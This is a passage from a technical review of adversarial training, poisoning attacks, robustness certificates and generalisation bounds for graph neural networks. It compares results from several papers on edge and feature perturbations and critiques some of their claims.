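These limits are strict for poorly connected nodes. The attacker can edit one edge at a node with two or three neighbours, and none at a node with one neighbour. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours, so the attacker can change no more than one edge at each of them. He can still affect a protected node indirectly by editing its neighbours' edges. Gosch and colleagues say that there is no clear procedure for choosing local budgets and that experts have to set them for each application.

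Their attack, LR-BCD, extends the block attack PR-BCD by changing only how it returns to the allowed set. Projecting exactly onto thousands of overlapping limits is too hard to do at every step, so LR-BCD uses a greedy rule:

1. Sort the candidate flips by their current value, highest first.
2. Accept a flip if the global budget and the local budgets of both its end nodes have room for it, and deduct it from all three.
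3. Otherwise skip it and try the next one, until the global budget runs out.

The greedy rule can miss the best combination. Suppose every node has a local budget of one, the global budget is two, and there are three candidate flips: $a$–$b$ with value 0.9, $a$–$c$ with 0.8 and $b$–$d$ with 0.8. The rule accepts $a$–$b$, which uses up the budgets of $a$ and $b$ and rules out the other two flips. Its total is 0.9, but those two flips together would have given 1.6.

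The loss seems to be small in practice. On Cora-ML, LR-BCD with unlimited local budgets did about as much damage as PR-BCD. With limited local budgets it did less, as expected of a more restricted attacker, but still lowered accuracy considerably.

Local budgets also changed what the model learned. On Karate Club, a small social network, GPRGNN almost ignored the edges after training with a global budget alone, but still used them after training with local budgets.

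### Accuracy on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues repeated the comparison in an inductive setting. They removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph and labelled 20 nodes per class. The test set contained 10% of all nodes, and most of the rest served as unlabelled training nodes. They still used self-training, but the pseudo-labels contained no information about the test nodes. The training budget was 20%, and each figure is an average over three random splits.

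On Citeseer, GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training had an accuracy of 73.7% on clean data and 70.1% under an LR-BCD attack with a budget of 25%. An ordinary GCN had 72.0% on clean data and 45.3% under the same attack. The budget is a percentage of the test nodes' edges, not of all edges in the graph. With about 211 test nodes and 3.5 neighbours per node, 25% is roughly 90 edge flips.

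That comparison changes the architecture, the labels and the training method all at once. The appendix of the paper makes it possible to separate them. The next table gives accuracy under LR-BCD at 25%, with each column adding one ingredient:

| Data set | GCN | GPRGNN | With self-training | With adversarial training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
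| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| Pubmed | 52.8% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% |

On Cora-ML, the three ingredients contribute about equally, at 8.5, 8.5 and 8.9 points. If we compared the trained GPRGNN only with an untrained GPRGNN, we would attribute 17.4 points to adversarial training, about twice its actual contribution. On Pubmed, adversarial training adds 12.9 points, clearly the most of the three. On Cora, it adds 2.4 points, which could be chance, because the standard errors of these accuracies are mostly between one and four points.

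Self-training helps here even though no information leaks from the test nodes. Part of its effect in the transductive experiments may therefore have been legitimate, because the model trained on a few thousand roughly labelled nodes instead of 140.

The effect of adversarial training also depends on the architecture. It raised the accuracy of a self-trained GCN under the same attack by only 1.0 to 3.6 points on these four data sets. Gosch and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed way in which a GCN combines neighbours. Training can change what a GCN takes from each neighbour but not how far information travels, while in GPRGNN it can change both. They use the term "robust diffusion" for adversarial training of a model that learns how to combine neighbours.

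Adversarial training hardly reduced GPRGNN's clean accuracy on the citation networks. It stayed within about half a percentage point of the ordinarily trained model's accuracy on Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML, and was 1.7 points higher on Pubmed. On Squirrel, a graph where neighbouring nodes often belong to different classes, clean accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.8%. Accuracy under attack rose from 28.4% to 33.8%, but these two figures had standard errors of four to five points.

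The case for local budgets looks weaker in these results than in the argument for them. Each cell of the next table gives two accuracies of the trained GPRGNN, first after training with local budgets and then after training with only a global one:

| Data set | Clean | Local attack, 25% | Global attack, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 73.7% / 72.6% | 70.1% / 68.5% | 60.9% / 64.3% |
| Cora | 82.4% / 79.9% | 70.0% / 72.1% | 60.9% / 66.3% |
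| Cora-ML | 83.3% / 82.5% | 74.4% / 76.7% | 60.8% / 69.0% |
| Pubmed | 80.5% / 80.4% | 74.7% / 76.3% | 59.9% / 68.8% |

Gosch and colleagues point to Citeseer, where each model does best against the attack it trained on. On the other three data sets, global training gave slightly better protection even against the local attack. This is plausible, because the global perturbation set contains every graph in the local one, and false edges do little harm to a model that uses few edges. Local budgets preserve the use of the graph, which is worth at most 2.5 points of clean accuracy on these data sets. They should matter more on data where the features alone carry little information.

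A classifier that uses only node features is a natural baseline, because no edge attack can lower its accuracy. Gosch and colleagues report that, on the arXiv graph, adversarial training with a 10% budget doubles the number of edits an attacker needs to push GPRGNN's accuracy below this baseline, compared with ordinary training.

The other results on arXiv are less encouraging. Every training node in arXiv has a label, so self-training is not involved. After training with local budgets at 5%, GPRGNN's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 53.5% under a 10% local attack but fell from 50.3% to 48.4% under a 10% global attack. Training against the global attack reduced accuracy under that same attack even further, to 44.4%. APPNP, a similar model with fixed coefficients, improved after training with local budgets, from 48.4% to 54.0% under the local attack and from 46.9% to 50.4% under the global one.

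Gosch and colleagues suspect that the graph's different structure is responsible. A weak training attack could also be partly responsible, because the graph has billions of node pairs and the attacker took 20 steps in training, compared with at least 400 in the tests.

### Training on graphs with high energy

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) kept the inductive setting and changed how the attacker picks a graph. The energy of a graph is the sum of the singular values of its adjacency matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. Four edges that meet at one hub have an energy of 4, and four separate edges have an energy of 8, so scattered edges have a higher energy than concentrated ones. Liu and colleagues observed that attacks raise the energy within a middle range of singular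 values.

Their training method uses this as a shortcut. The attacker takes a gradient step on the edges to raise the loss, then adds a small constant to the singular values in the chosen range. This produces a matrix with fractional entries, which the published algorithm never returns to the edge budget. The loss on this matrix therefore has no fixed relation to the worst-case loss over real graphs, so evidence for the method has to come from separate attacks.

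On Citeseer with a 25% local attack, GPRGNN had an accuracy of 70.3% after this training and 65.4% after training with LR-BCD. But the same experiments also tested the claims of Gosch and colleagues, and the results differ widely. The table gives accuracy under LR-BCD at 25%, where "trained" means adversarially trained with LR-BCD:

| Data set and source | Ordinary GCN | Trained GCN | Trained GPRGNN |
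|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, Gosch and colleagues | 45.3% | 56.2% | 70.1% |
| Citeseer, Liu and colleagues | 53.7% | 67.6% | 65.4% |
| Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues | 48.5% | 59.4% | 74.4% |
| Cora-ML, Liu and colleagues | 67.5% | 71.4% | 68.9% |

In the later tests, the trained GCN does better than the trained GPRGNN, so the advantage of learnable mixing may depend on details of the set-up. The ordinary GCN's result on Cora-ML also differs by 19 points between the two papers, even though the attacks have the same name and budget. Such a large gap suggests that the later attack was weaker, although different data splits may contribute.

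The global attack that Liu and colleagues ran on Citeseer did not find the worst case within its budget. The model with the highest accuracy under that attack scored 73.1%, but the same model scored only 68.6% under the local attack with the same total budget. The global attacker could have made every edit that the local attacker made, so the model's worst-case accuracy under the global budget is at most 68.6%. Liu and colleagues also report two clean accuracies for GPRGNN on Citeseer without adversarial training, 74.4% and 63.6%, and their claim of a large gain in clean accuracy there depends on the lower one.

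### Transformers and learned attackers

Foth and colleagues used their continuous relaxations to attack five graph transformers. When computing path lengths, for example, they treat an edge of weight 0.1 as ten steps long, so a low-weight edge barely changes the shortest paths. In the worst cases, on graphs of how news stories spread, an attacker who added nodes and changed 2% of the edges halved a model's accuracy.

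Foth and colleagues then trained with the same attacks and report a substantial gain in robustness. They conclude that flexible transformers can learn to be more robust than classic GNNs, even though some were more fragile after ordinary training. Their conclusion agrees with the comparison of GPRGNN and GCN by Gosch and colleagues but conflicts with the later tests on Citeseer and Cora-ML.

Yang and colleagues replaced the search for an attack with a generator, a second neural network that learns to produce harmful changes while the GNN learns to withstand them. This saves computation because the attack no longer has to be found from scratch at every update. To attack edges, the generator scores the existing ones and deletes those with the highest scores. It can't add edges, so the GNN is never trained on graphs with false neighbours.

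Most of their evidence concerns clean accuracy. They applied their main method, which perturbs hidden layers, to three architectures on seven data sets, and compared generated perturbations with random ones. Random noise did better in 11 of the 21 combinations of architecture and data set, and the generator did better in 10. Adversarial perturbations thus add nothing over random noise when the aim is to help the model generalise to unaltered data.

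Their tests also include a GCN trained with the edge attack of Xu and colleagues. Its clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 87.8% on Cora, but fell from 82.1% to 72.4% on Penn94 and from 50.7% to 39.0% on Squirrel, where neighbours often belong to different classes. The claim that adversarial training on edges does not reduce accuracy therefore holds mainly for citation networks.

*AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that can add and delete edges. It assigns every candidate pair of nodes a flip probability based on their features, and the GNN trains on the resulting fractional graph, as in the method of Xu and colleagues. A third network, the discriminator, penalises graphs that look unrealistic as a whole. The aim is to avoid edits that change the correct label by excluding implausible graphs, rather than by counting edits at each node.

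The idea is attractive because counting edits treats them all alike, while one false link between unrelated papers may be more suspicious than three between similar ones. But the standard of realism changes as the discriminator trains, so the training loss can't be a worst case over a fixed set of graphs. AdvSynGNN also combines this game with a transformer, pretraining, correction of predicted labels and an ensemble, so its overall accuracy is weak evidence of how much the adversarial part helps.

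### When the attacker moves first

In a poisoning attack, the attacker chooses the altered training graph $\hat{\mathcal{G}}$ to solve

$$\max_{\hat{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})}\;E_{\text{test}}\big(\theta(\hat{\mathcal{G}})\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad\theta(\hat{\mathcal{G}})=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\hat{\mathcal{G}})$$

The min–max inequality guarantees that the player who moves second never does worse, but it applies only when one player minimises the same quantity that the other maximises. Here the learner moves second, but the inequality does not apply because the learner minimises the loss on the labelled nodes of the altered graph, while the attacker maximises errors at the test nodes.

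Suppose the learner chooses between two models. The first has a test error of 20% on every allowed graph and the second has 90%. If the attacker finds a graph on which the second model has the lower training loss, the learner picks that model and gets a test error of 90%. The min–max value of the game over test errors is only 20%, but the learner can't observe the test errors, so it can't use them to choose the better model.

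Memorisation also fails under poisoning. A model that stores its training graph is perfectly robust to transductive evasion, but a poisoning attacker alters the graph before the model stores it. Self-training has the same weakness, since the first model computes its pseudo-labels on the altered graph.

Adversarial training still gives one guarantee, the graph version of the bound for altered training data. Flipping the same pair twice restores it. If the poisoner made at most $\Delta$ flips, the clean graph is therefore within $\Delta$ flips of the altered graph, and for every $\theta$

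$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{G})_i,y_i\big)\;\le\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}_\Delta(\hat{\mathcal{G}})}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i,y_i\big)$$

As with images, this requires an exact maximum and correct labels, but not a copy of the clean graph.

Local budgets can break the guarantee because they depend on the number of neighbours. For example, a node with four neighbours has a local budget of two. If the poisoner deletes two of its edges, the learner calculates a budget of one from the two neighbours that remain. Restoring the original edges would take two flips, so the clean graph lies outside the learner's perturbation set. To include it, the learner would have to set larger local budgets than the poisoner had.

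The bound also covers only the $m$ labelled nodes. With a two-layer GCN, an attacker can rewire edges around a test node that is far from every labelled node without changing the training loss. Such edits therefore don't help the inner maximisation, and training doesn't penalise the model for being vulnerable to them.

Many defences against poisoning therefore try to repair the graph instead. Liu and colleagues list several, including GCN-Jaccard, which filters edges by how similar the two nodes' features are, and GCN-SVD, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation. Neither repair helps against a poisoner who leaves the edges alone and flips the labels of a few training nodes, and the bound doesn't cover that attack either.

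## Bounds that can be proved, on attacked graphs and on unseen data

The phrase "upper bound" can refer to two different guarantees. A certificate limits the worst-case loss, or the number of errors, of one model on one given graph. A generalisation bound limits how much the worst-case loss can rise between the training data and data the learner hasn't seen. A guarantee about new data needs both:

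$$\text{worst-case loss on new data}\;\le\;\text{certificate on the training data}\;+\;\text{generalisation bound}$$

Either term can be so large that the sum excludes nothing.

### A convex bound for Markov networks

For one older type of graph model, the learner can minimise a certificate directly. *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (Zhou and Vorobeychik, 2020) studied associative Markov networks, which give a score $S$ to every labelling of the whole graph. The score is the sum of a term for each node, based on its features and label, and a bonus for each edge whose ends have the same label. The model predicts the labelling with the highest score.

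Let $\hat y$ be the true labelling, and let the attacker delete at most $D$ edges. The learner minimises the following loss, plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\max_{y,\;\tilde{\mathcal{G}}}\;\Big[\text{number of nodes where } y \text{ differs from } \hat y\;+\;S(y,\tilde{\mathcal{G}})-S(\hat y,\tilde{\mathcal{G}})\Big]$$

This loss is at least the number of errors on any allowed graph. If the model predicts $y$, then $y$ scores at least as high as $\hat y$, so the difference in scores can't be negative.

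The maximum is hard to compute because each edge contributes a product of three yes-or-no choices: whether the attacker keeps the edge, whether one end has a given label, and whether the other end has it too. Zhou and Vorobeychik replaced each product with a variable that can't exceed any of the three, and allowed all the choices to be fractions. This turns the attacker's problem into a linear program whose maximum is at least as high as the true one.

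For example, a node may belong to class A while its own features favour class B by 0.5. It has two neighbours that clearly belong to A, and each edge between nodes of the same class adds 2 to the score. Class A leads by 3.5 on the clean graph, by 1.5 after one deletion and by $-0.5$ after two. The loss is 1 minus this lead, with a minimum of zero, so an attacker who can delete only one whole edge causes no loss. The relaxed attacker deletes half of each edge, gives the node half of label B, and reaches a loss of 0.75. This loss is a loose upper bound on the number of errors, but because it is below 1 and errors come in whole numbers, it still proves that there are none.

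The 0.75 can be proved without searching for an attack. If a penalty of 0.75 is subtracted from the loss for each deletion, no relaxed attack on this node gives a positive result, so the loss is at most $0.75D$. Linear programming duality generalises this argument by looking for the smallest penalties that leave no attack with a positive result. Finding the penalties and finding the weights are both minimisations, so the learner can do them together in a single convex quadratic program. A solver can find the global minimum without running an inner attack. This works because the score is linear in the weights, which isn't true of a GNN.

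Zhou and Vorobeychik also let the attacker add edges, but only between nodes with different true labels, because they expected other additions to help the classifier. If the bonus is the same for every class, this restriction doesn't weaken the attacker. But if class B has a larger bonus than class A, an attacker could gain by linking two A nodes that the model is close to labelling B, and the bound doesn't cover that attack.

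They also limited how much the relaxation can cost. With $K$ classes, $|E|$ edges, a weight $C$ on the loss, and $w_{\max}$ for the largest edge bonus in the true optimum, the relaxed optimum exceeds the true one by at most

$$\frac{K+3}{K+4}\;C\,|E|\,w_{\max}$$

The graph of Reuters news articles has 862 nodes, 1,860 edges and two classes, so on the whole graph this is $1{,}550\,C\,w_{\max}$. A model with all weights at zero ignores its input and has a loss term of $862\,C$. Once the largest bonus, $w_{\max}$, exceeds about 0.56, the theorem guarantees less than that model achieves. The proof also seems incomplete, because it compares the relaxed attack with a rounded one that meets the deletion budget only on average.

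The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. On four data sets, changing a small share of the edges made an ordinary Markov network less accurate than a linear classifier that uses only node features. The robust network lost accuracy much more slowly and stayed above that baseline. A poisoning attack designed for GCNs also had almost no effect on it, whereas the adversarial training of Xu and colleagues did not effectively defend a GCN against the same attack. This comparison favours the Markov network, since the attack was not designed for it. On clean data, Markov networks and GCNs had similar accuracy, although the GCN became more accurate on one data set when Zhou and Vorobeychik removed misleading links.

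### Certified training for graph convolutional networks

The first certificates for GCNs covered changes to node features. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) considered binary features, such as the presence or absence of a word, and limited the number of flips at each node and in the whole graph. If the edges are fixed, each GCN layer is a linear map followed by ReLU, so the convex relaxation that Wong and Kolter built for image classifiers also applies. The main change is in how each neuron's range is calculated.

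Suppose that two possible word flips at node $i$ would lower a neuron's input by 0.5 and 0.3, and that two at its neighbour $j$ would lower it by 0.4 and 0.35. With one flip allowed per node and two in total, the input can fall by at most $0.5+0.4=0.9$. With two flips per node and three in total, it can fall by up to $0.5+0.4+0.35=1.25$. Sorting the flips by their effect gives the exact range in the first layer. The final bound on the margin is still loose because different neurons may reach their extremes under different flips. Zügner and Günnemann trained on this bound for both labelled and unlabelled nodes and reported much better robustness with little loss of accuracy.

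Edge changes are harder to certify because a two-layer GCN uses each edge twice. The attacker's choice then appears in products of two unknowns, such as $uv$, where $u$ is an edge weight and $v$ is a value that also depends on the edges. In 2020 the same two researchers wrote the problem as a bilinear program (one with such products) and solved it by branch and bound, which splits the range of a variable and bounds each part separately.

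Splitting a variable's range can make the relaxation much tighter. If $u$ and $v$ both lie between 0 and 1, the standard linear relaxation at $u=v=0.5$ allows the product $uv$ to be anything from 0 to 0.5. If we split the range of $u$ at 0.5, the relaxation allows only the correct value, 0.25. Zügner and Günnemann certified up to twice as many nodes by splitting as with an ordinary linear relaxation. But each split creates more problems to solve, so the method is better suited to checking a trained model than to running inside every training step.

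### Sparse smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer, so its guarantee doesn't require analysing the network's layers. For images, the alteration is usually Gaussian noise. In a two-class problem, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the model assigns a share $p$ of the noisy copies to the winning class, no alteration shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in Euclidean length can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, this length is about 0.32.

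Sparse smoothing, which Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann introduced in 2020, adapts the idea to graphs. It deletes each existing edge with one probability and adds each missing edge with a much smaller one. If the probabilities were equal, false edges could far outnumber real ones in a sparse graph. For example, flipping each pair of nodes in Cora with probability 10% would add about 366,000 false edges to a graph with 5,429 real ones.

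The proof uses the overlap between the noisy versions of the clean graph and those of the attacked graph. Take a deletion probability of 0.4 and an addition probability of 0.001, and suppose the attacker deletes one edge. The noise distributions then differ only at that pair of nodes:

| Noisy graph | Probability from the clean graph | Probability from the attacked graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
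| Contains the edge | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| Lacks the edge | 0.4 | 0.999 | 2.5 |

One deletion makes any set of noisy graphs at most 2.5 times as likely as before. If 10% of the votes on the clean graph go against the winning class, at most 25% go against it after the deletion, and the class still wins. Two deletions can multiply the opposing share by about 6.2, so it could rise from 10% to 62%. A certificate against two deletions therefore requires the winning class to have more than 92% of the votes on the clean graph.

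Additions are much harder to certify. If the attacker adds an edge, noisy graphs that contain it become 600 times as likely, so the winning class needs more than 99.92% of the votes. The true share is unknown, so the certificate must use a lower confidence limit from a finite sample. Even if 1,000 random graphs all vote for the same class, the 99% confidence limit is only 99.5%, and the node fails the test. Passing would take about 5,500 unanimous votes.

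In adversarial training, a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss under noise. The guarantee from smoothing runs from average behavior to the worst case instead. If the model usually gives the same answer under noise, no small attack can change the majority vote. This guarantee doesn't cover a single run of the original model, which may still fail on the attacked graph.

The smoothing noise in this example also makes far more changes than the training budget allows, about 5,800 to Cora on average compared with 271 for a 5% budget. We therefore can't infer from a low worst-case loss within that budget how often the noisy votes agree. Gosch and colleagues report that their adversarial training nonetheless raised both certifiable robustness and robustness to known attacks to the level of the best defences for GNNs. The upper-bound interpretation doesn't explain this empirical finding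 about their models.

### One budget for many nodes

A certificate for a single node assumes that the attacker spends the whole shared budget on that node, so adding up these certificates overestimates the damage. Schuchardt and colleagues (2021) developed collective certificates, which give an upper bound on how many nodes one attacker can affect at once.

Suppose 1,000 nodes depend on separate parts of the graph, and each node's prediction is certified against one edit in its part but not against two. If the attacker can make four edits in total, the separate certificates guarantee none of the predictions, because all four edits could fall in any one node's part. But changing a prediction takes at least two edits, so the attacker can change at most two predictions, and the collective certificate guarantees that at least 998 stay the same.

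In a real graph the parts overlap, so one edit can affect the predictions for several nodes. Finding the largest possible number of changed predictions is an integer program, and allowing fractional choices gives a valid upper bound on that number. On Citeseer, Schuchardt and colleagues raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. The improvement depends on locality, so it should be smaller where many predictions depend on the same hub.

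### Generalisation under attack for independent samples

For images, the simplest generalisation bound is hardly affected by an attacker. Suppose the learner chooses among $N$ classifiers, fixed in advance, using $n$ independent training images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust error of every one of them on new images exceeds its robust error on the training set by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

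The formula is the same with or without an attacker, because the worst-case outcome for one classifier on one image is still either an error or not, and the images are still independent. With 50,000 images, $10^{100}$ classifiers and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 4.8 percentage points.

A neural network has continuous weights, so $N$ is infinite. A common solution is a covering number, the smallest number of representative functions such that every function in the class is close to one of them. The attacker matters here because two networks can agree closely on clean images and still differ on altered ones, so the representatives must also match the networks' worst-case losses.

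In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) treated the attack as a map that changes each input into its worst altered version. The altered data form a distribution close to the original one, which connects the problem to distributionally robust optimisation. They used covering numbers to derive bounds for support vector machines and deep networks, under a condition on how fast the loss can change with the input.

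Node classification breaks the assumption of independent samples, because all the nodes share one graph.

### Bounds for feature attacks on nodes

*Towards Generalization Bounds of GCNs for Adversarially Robust Node Classification* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the independence assumption with a random choice of which nodes have labels. The attacker can change every node's features by at most $\epsilon$ in a chosen norm but can't change the edges. The bound depends on transductive Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the possible worst-case losses can match random signs assigned to the nodes.

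For a GCN with $L$ layers and $K$ classes, on a graph with $n$ nodes of which $m$ have labels, this complexity is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{m(n-m)}}\;\frac{4K}{\gamma}\big(\sqrt{L\ln2}+1\big)\,\|g(A)\|_\infty^{L}\,\omega^{L}\,\big(B\|X\|+\epsilon s\big)$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the lead the true class should have, and $\omega$ limits the norm of each weight matrix. The graph filter $g(A)$ is the scaled adjacency matrix the layers use, and $\|g(A)\|_\infty$ is its largest absolute row sum. The factors $B$ and $s$ depend on the norms involved. For an attack with a separate limit on each feature, Wen and colleagues recommend limiting the sum of absolute weights, which makes $s=1$. Other choices can make the $\epsilon$ term grow with the number of features.

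The filter can affect the bound more than the attack does. In a graph whose nodes have between 1 and 100 neighbours, the unscaled filter $A+I$ has a norm of 101, so two layers contribute a factor of 10,201. With the symmetric scaling of an ordinary GCN, this factor is at most 100 by Wen and colleagues' formula. Dividing each row by the number of neighbours makes it exactly 1, however deep the network.

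The theorem also contains a certificate. Wen and colleagues show that no allowed feature attack can lower a node's margin by more than

$$\Psi=2\,\epsilon\,s\,\|g(A)\|_\infty^{L}\times(\text{a product of weight norms})$$

If both layers of a two-layer model have a weight norm of 5, the filter norm is 1 and $\epsilon=0.01$, then $\Psi=0.5$, and any node with a clean margin above 0.5 is safe. The training term in the theorem counts the nodes whose clean margin is at most $\gamma+\Psi$. The learner can compute this count exactly without running an attack, so the bound avoids the usual problem that PGD may miss the maximum, although multiplying norms across layers is a crude way to do this.

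This theory allows a different altered feature matrix for each node's loss, while the training objective in the experiments uses one matrix for all nodes. Maximizing each node's loss separately gives a total at least as high as maximizing them together with one shared matrix, so the theorem also covers the shared attack.

In *Adversarial Robust Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) returned to covering numbers, building a cover for the set of perturbations. They used the entire perturbed feature matrix instead of treating each node separately. Their high-probability bound applies to a range of GNN architectures.

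### Bounds that include edge changes

A different method covers edge changes as well as feature changes. It relies on uniform stability, which measures how much a model's loss can change if we replace one training example. Cao, Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, proved that for a GCN with $K$ layers and a normalised filter, after $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on $n$ training nodes, the expected gap is of the order

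$$(\eta K C_G)^T\left(\frac{2\alpha_g\,\epsilon_A}{d_{\min}+1}+\frac{K C_G}{n}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_A$ is the edge budget, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest number of neighbours any node has, and $\alpha_g$ measures how sensitive the loss gradient is to the filter. The constant $C_G$ combines the norms of the filter, weights and features. The proof requires the loss and activation function to be smooth, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes the training nodes are drawn from a single distribution.

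More labelled nodes shrink only the second term in the large brackets. The edge budget $\epsilon_A$ contributes a fixed amount however large the training set is, and any whole edge flip makes $\epsilon_A$ at least 1. Cao and colleagues suggest that the budget becomes negligible in a large graph because $\epsilon_A$ divided by the number of nodes goes to zero, but the bound contains $\epsilon_A$ itself, not that ratio.

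The budget is also local. Cao and colleagues measure a change to the adjacency matrix by its largest row sum, the number of flips at the most heavily edited node. With $\epsilon_A=1$, the attacker can give every node in Cora one new edge, a total of 1,354 flips, whereas a global budget of one would allow only a single flip in the whole graph.

One step in the edge theorem looks wrong for the symmetric filter that ordinary GCNs use. The theorem assumes that edge changes alter the filter by at most $2\epsilon_A/(d_{\min}+1)$. Suppose a hub has 300 neighbours with no other edges, so $d_{\min}=1$, and the attacker links these neighbours in pairs. Each neighbour gains one edge, so $\epsilon_A=1$ and the limit is 1. But the hub's row in the filter changes by 2.24, because all 300 of its neighbour entries shrink. The limit does hold for the filter that divides each row by the number of neighbours.

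Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, study a different task, classifying whole graphs such as molecules. The graphs are independent samples, so standard theory applies more easily. The attacker may change the feature matrix by at most $\epsilon$ and replace the edges with any others.

PAC-Bayesian theory compares a probability distribution over models, fixed before seeing the data, with one that depends on training. The further apart the two are, the larger the possible gap. Sun and Lin centre the second distribution on the trained weights and add as much Gaussian noise as the margin allows. For a GCN with $l$ layers of width at most $h$ and $m$ training graphs, the gap is at most of the order

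$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,l^2h\ln(lh)\,\Phi+\ln(ml/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}$$

where $B$ now limits the norm of the features, and $\Phi$ grows with the product of the squared weight norms.

The bound contains no edge budget and, unlike an earlier bound, doesn't grow with the largest number of neighbours. This is because the symmetric filter has a spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) of at most 1 for every graph. If $\epsilon$ is no larger than $B$, the attack at most doubles the main term.

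Edge attacks can still do harm, because the bound limits only the gap, and the worst-case loss on the training graphs can be very high if the attacker can rewrite all the edges. Sun and Lin conclude that a learner can ignore edge attacks when thinking about generalisation and concentrate on the training problem. But that problem includes a maximum over graphs, which PGD and its variants can't guarantee to find.

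| Result | Attack | Effect of the budget | Effect of depth | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Features | Linear | Norms to the power of the depth | Largest row sum |
| Cao and colleagues, stability | Features or edges | Linear, and more labels don't reduce it | Exponential, and again in the number of steps | Largest row sum, to a power that grows with depth squared |
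| Sun and Lin | Features, with any edges | Linear in $\epsilon$, none for edges | Product of weight norms | None for a GCN |

### The size of the bounds on real data

None of the three bounds with explicit formulas appears to give a useful number on a standard benchmark. To the complexity term, the bound of Wen and colleagues adds two terms that don't depend on the model. With Cora's 2,708 nodes and 140 labels, these two terms are about 0.45 and, at 95% confidence, 0.11, so the bound allows a gap of 56 percentage points even without the complexity term.

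The complexity term itself is much larger. With a limit on each feature and the recommended weight norm, it is at least 29 for a two-layer GCN on Cora, even when $\epsilon=0$. Smaller weights don't help, because they also shrink the margins the network can reach. The difference between two error rates can't exceed 1, so a bound of 29 or more doesn't restrict it.

The PAC-Bayesian bound has a similar problem. With the constants in the proof, the bound for a two-layer network only 16 units wide can fall below 1 only with more than 30,000 training graphs, but PROTEINS, a common benchmark for graph classification, has 1,113.

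The stability bound leaves out its constants, so it doesn't give a definite number, but its form is discouraging. If $\eta KC_G$ is 1.1, 200 training steps multiply the bracket by about 190 million. The filter norm is raised to the fourth power in $C_G$ with two layers and to the 26th with six.

A held-out sample gives a far better bound. Suppose a learner sets aside 1,000 randomly chosen nodes, doesn't use their labels in training, and computes a certificate for each one. With 95% confidence, the share of failures among all the unlabelled nodes is at most 3.9 percentage points above the share in the sample. The calculation doesn't use the depth, the filter or the weight norms. The bound applies only to the unlabelled nodes of that graph, so it doesn't cover papers that join the citation network later.

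The theorems may still help explain which choices affect generalisation. Wen and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both trained GCNs against PGD attacks on features, and found that the generalisation gap was larger with unnormalised filters and smaller with stronger regularisation. The gap generally grew with depth, as the theory predicts, but in Wen and colleagues' experiments it later levelled off or fell.

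These measurements are weaker support than they seem. Both papers measure the gap between training and test accuracy under attack, and this gap is also small when both accuracies are low. Wen and colleagues attribute the fall at greater depth to over-smoothing, in which the node representations become nearly identical. In that case, a smaller gap is a sign of a worse model. Strong regularisation can have the same effect, so the gap is informative only alongside the test accuracy.

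### Expected robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks*, averaged over perturbations instead of taking the maximum. They drew a graph from the data and a random alteration $\tilde X$ from the perturbation set, and asked how often the output moves by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr\big(\|f(A,\tilde X)-f(A,X)\|>\tau\big)\;\le\;\Pr\Big(\max_{\tilde X}\|f(A,\tilde X)-f(A,X)\|>\tau\Big)$$

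The inequality applies the upper-bound interpretation to changes in the output rather than to the loss, and its two sides can again be very far apart.

Abbahaddou and colleagues derived an upper bound on the left side for GCNs that depends on the norms of the weight matrices. They therefore proposed a GCN with nearly orthonormal weight matrices, which have spectral norms near 1. Training it doesn't require an attack. Small weight norms limit the effect of every feature change, including the worst one, so this design should also help against an attacker, even though the definition covers only the average effect.
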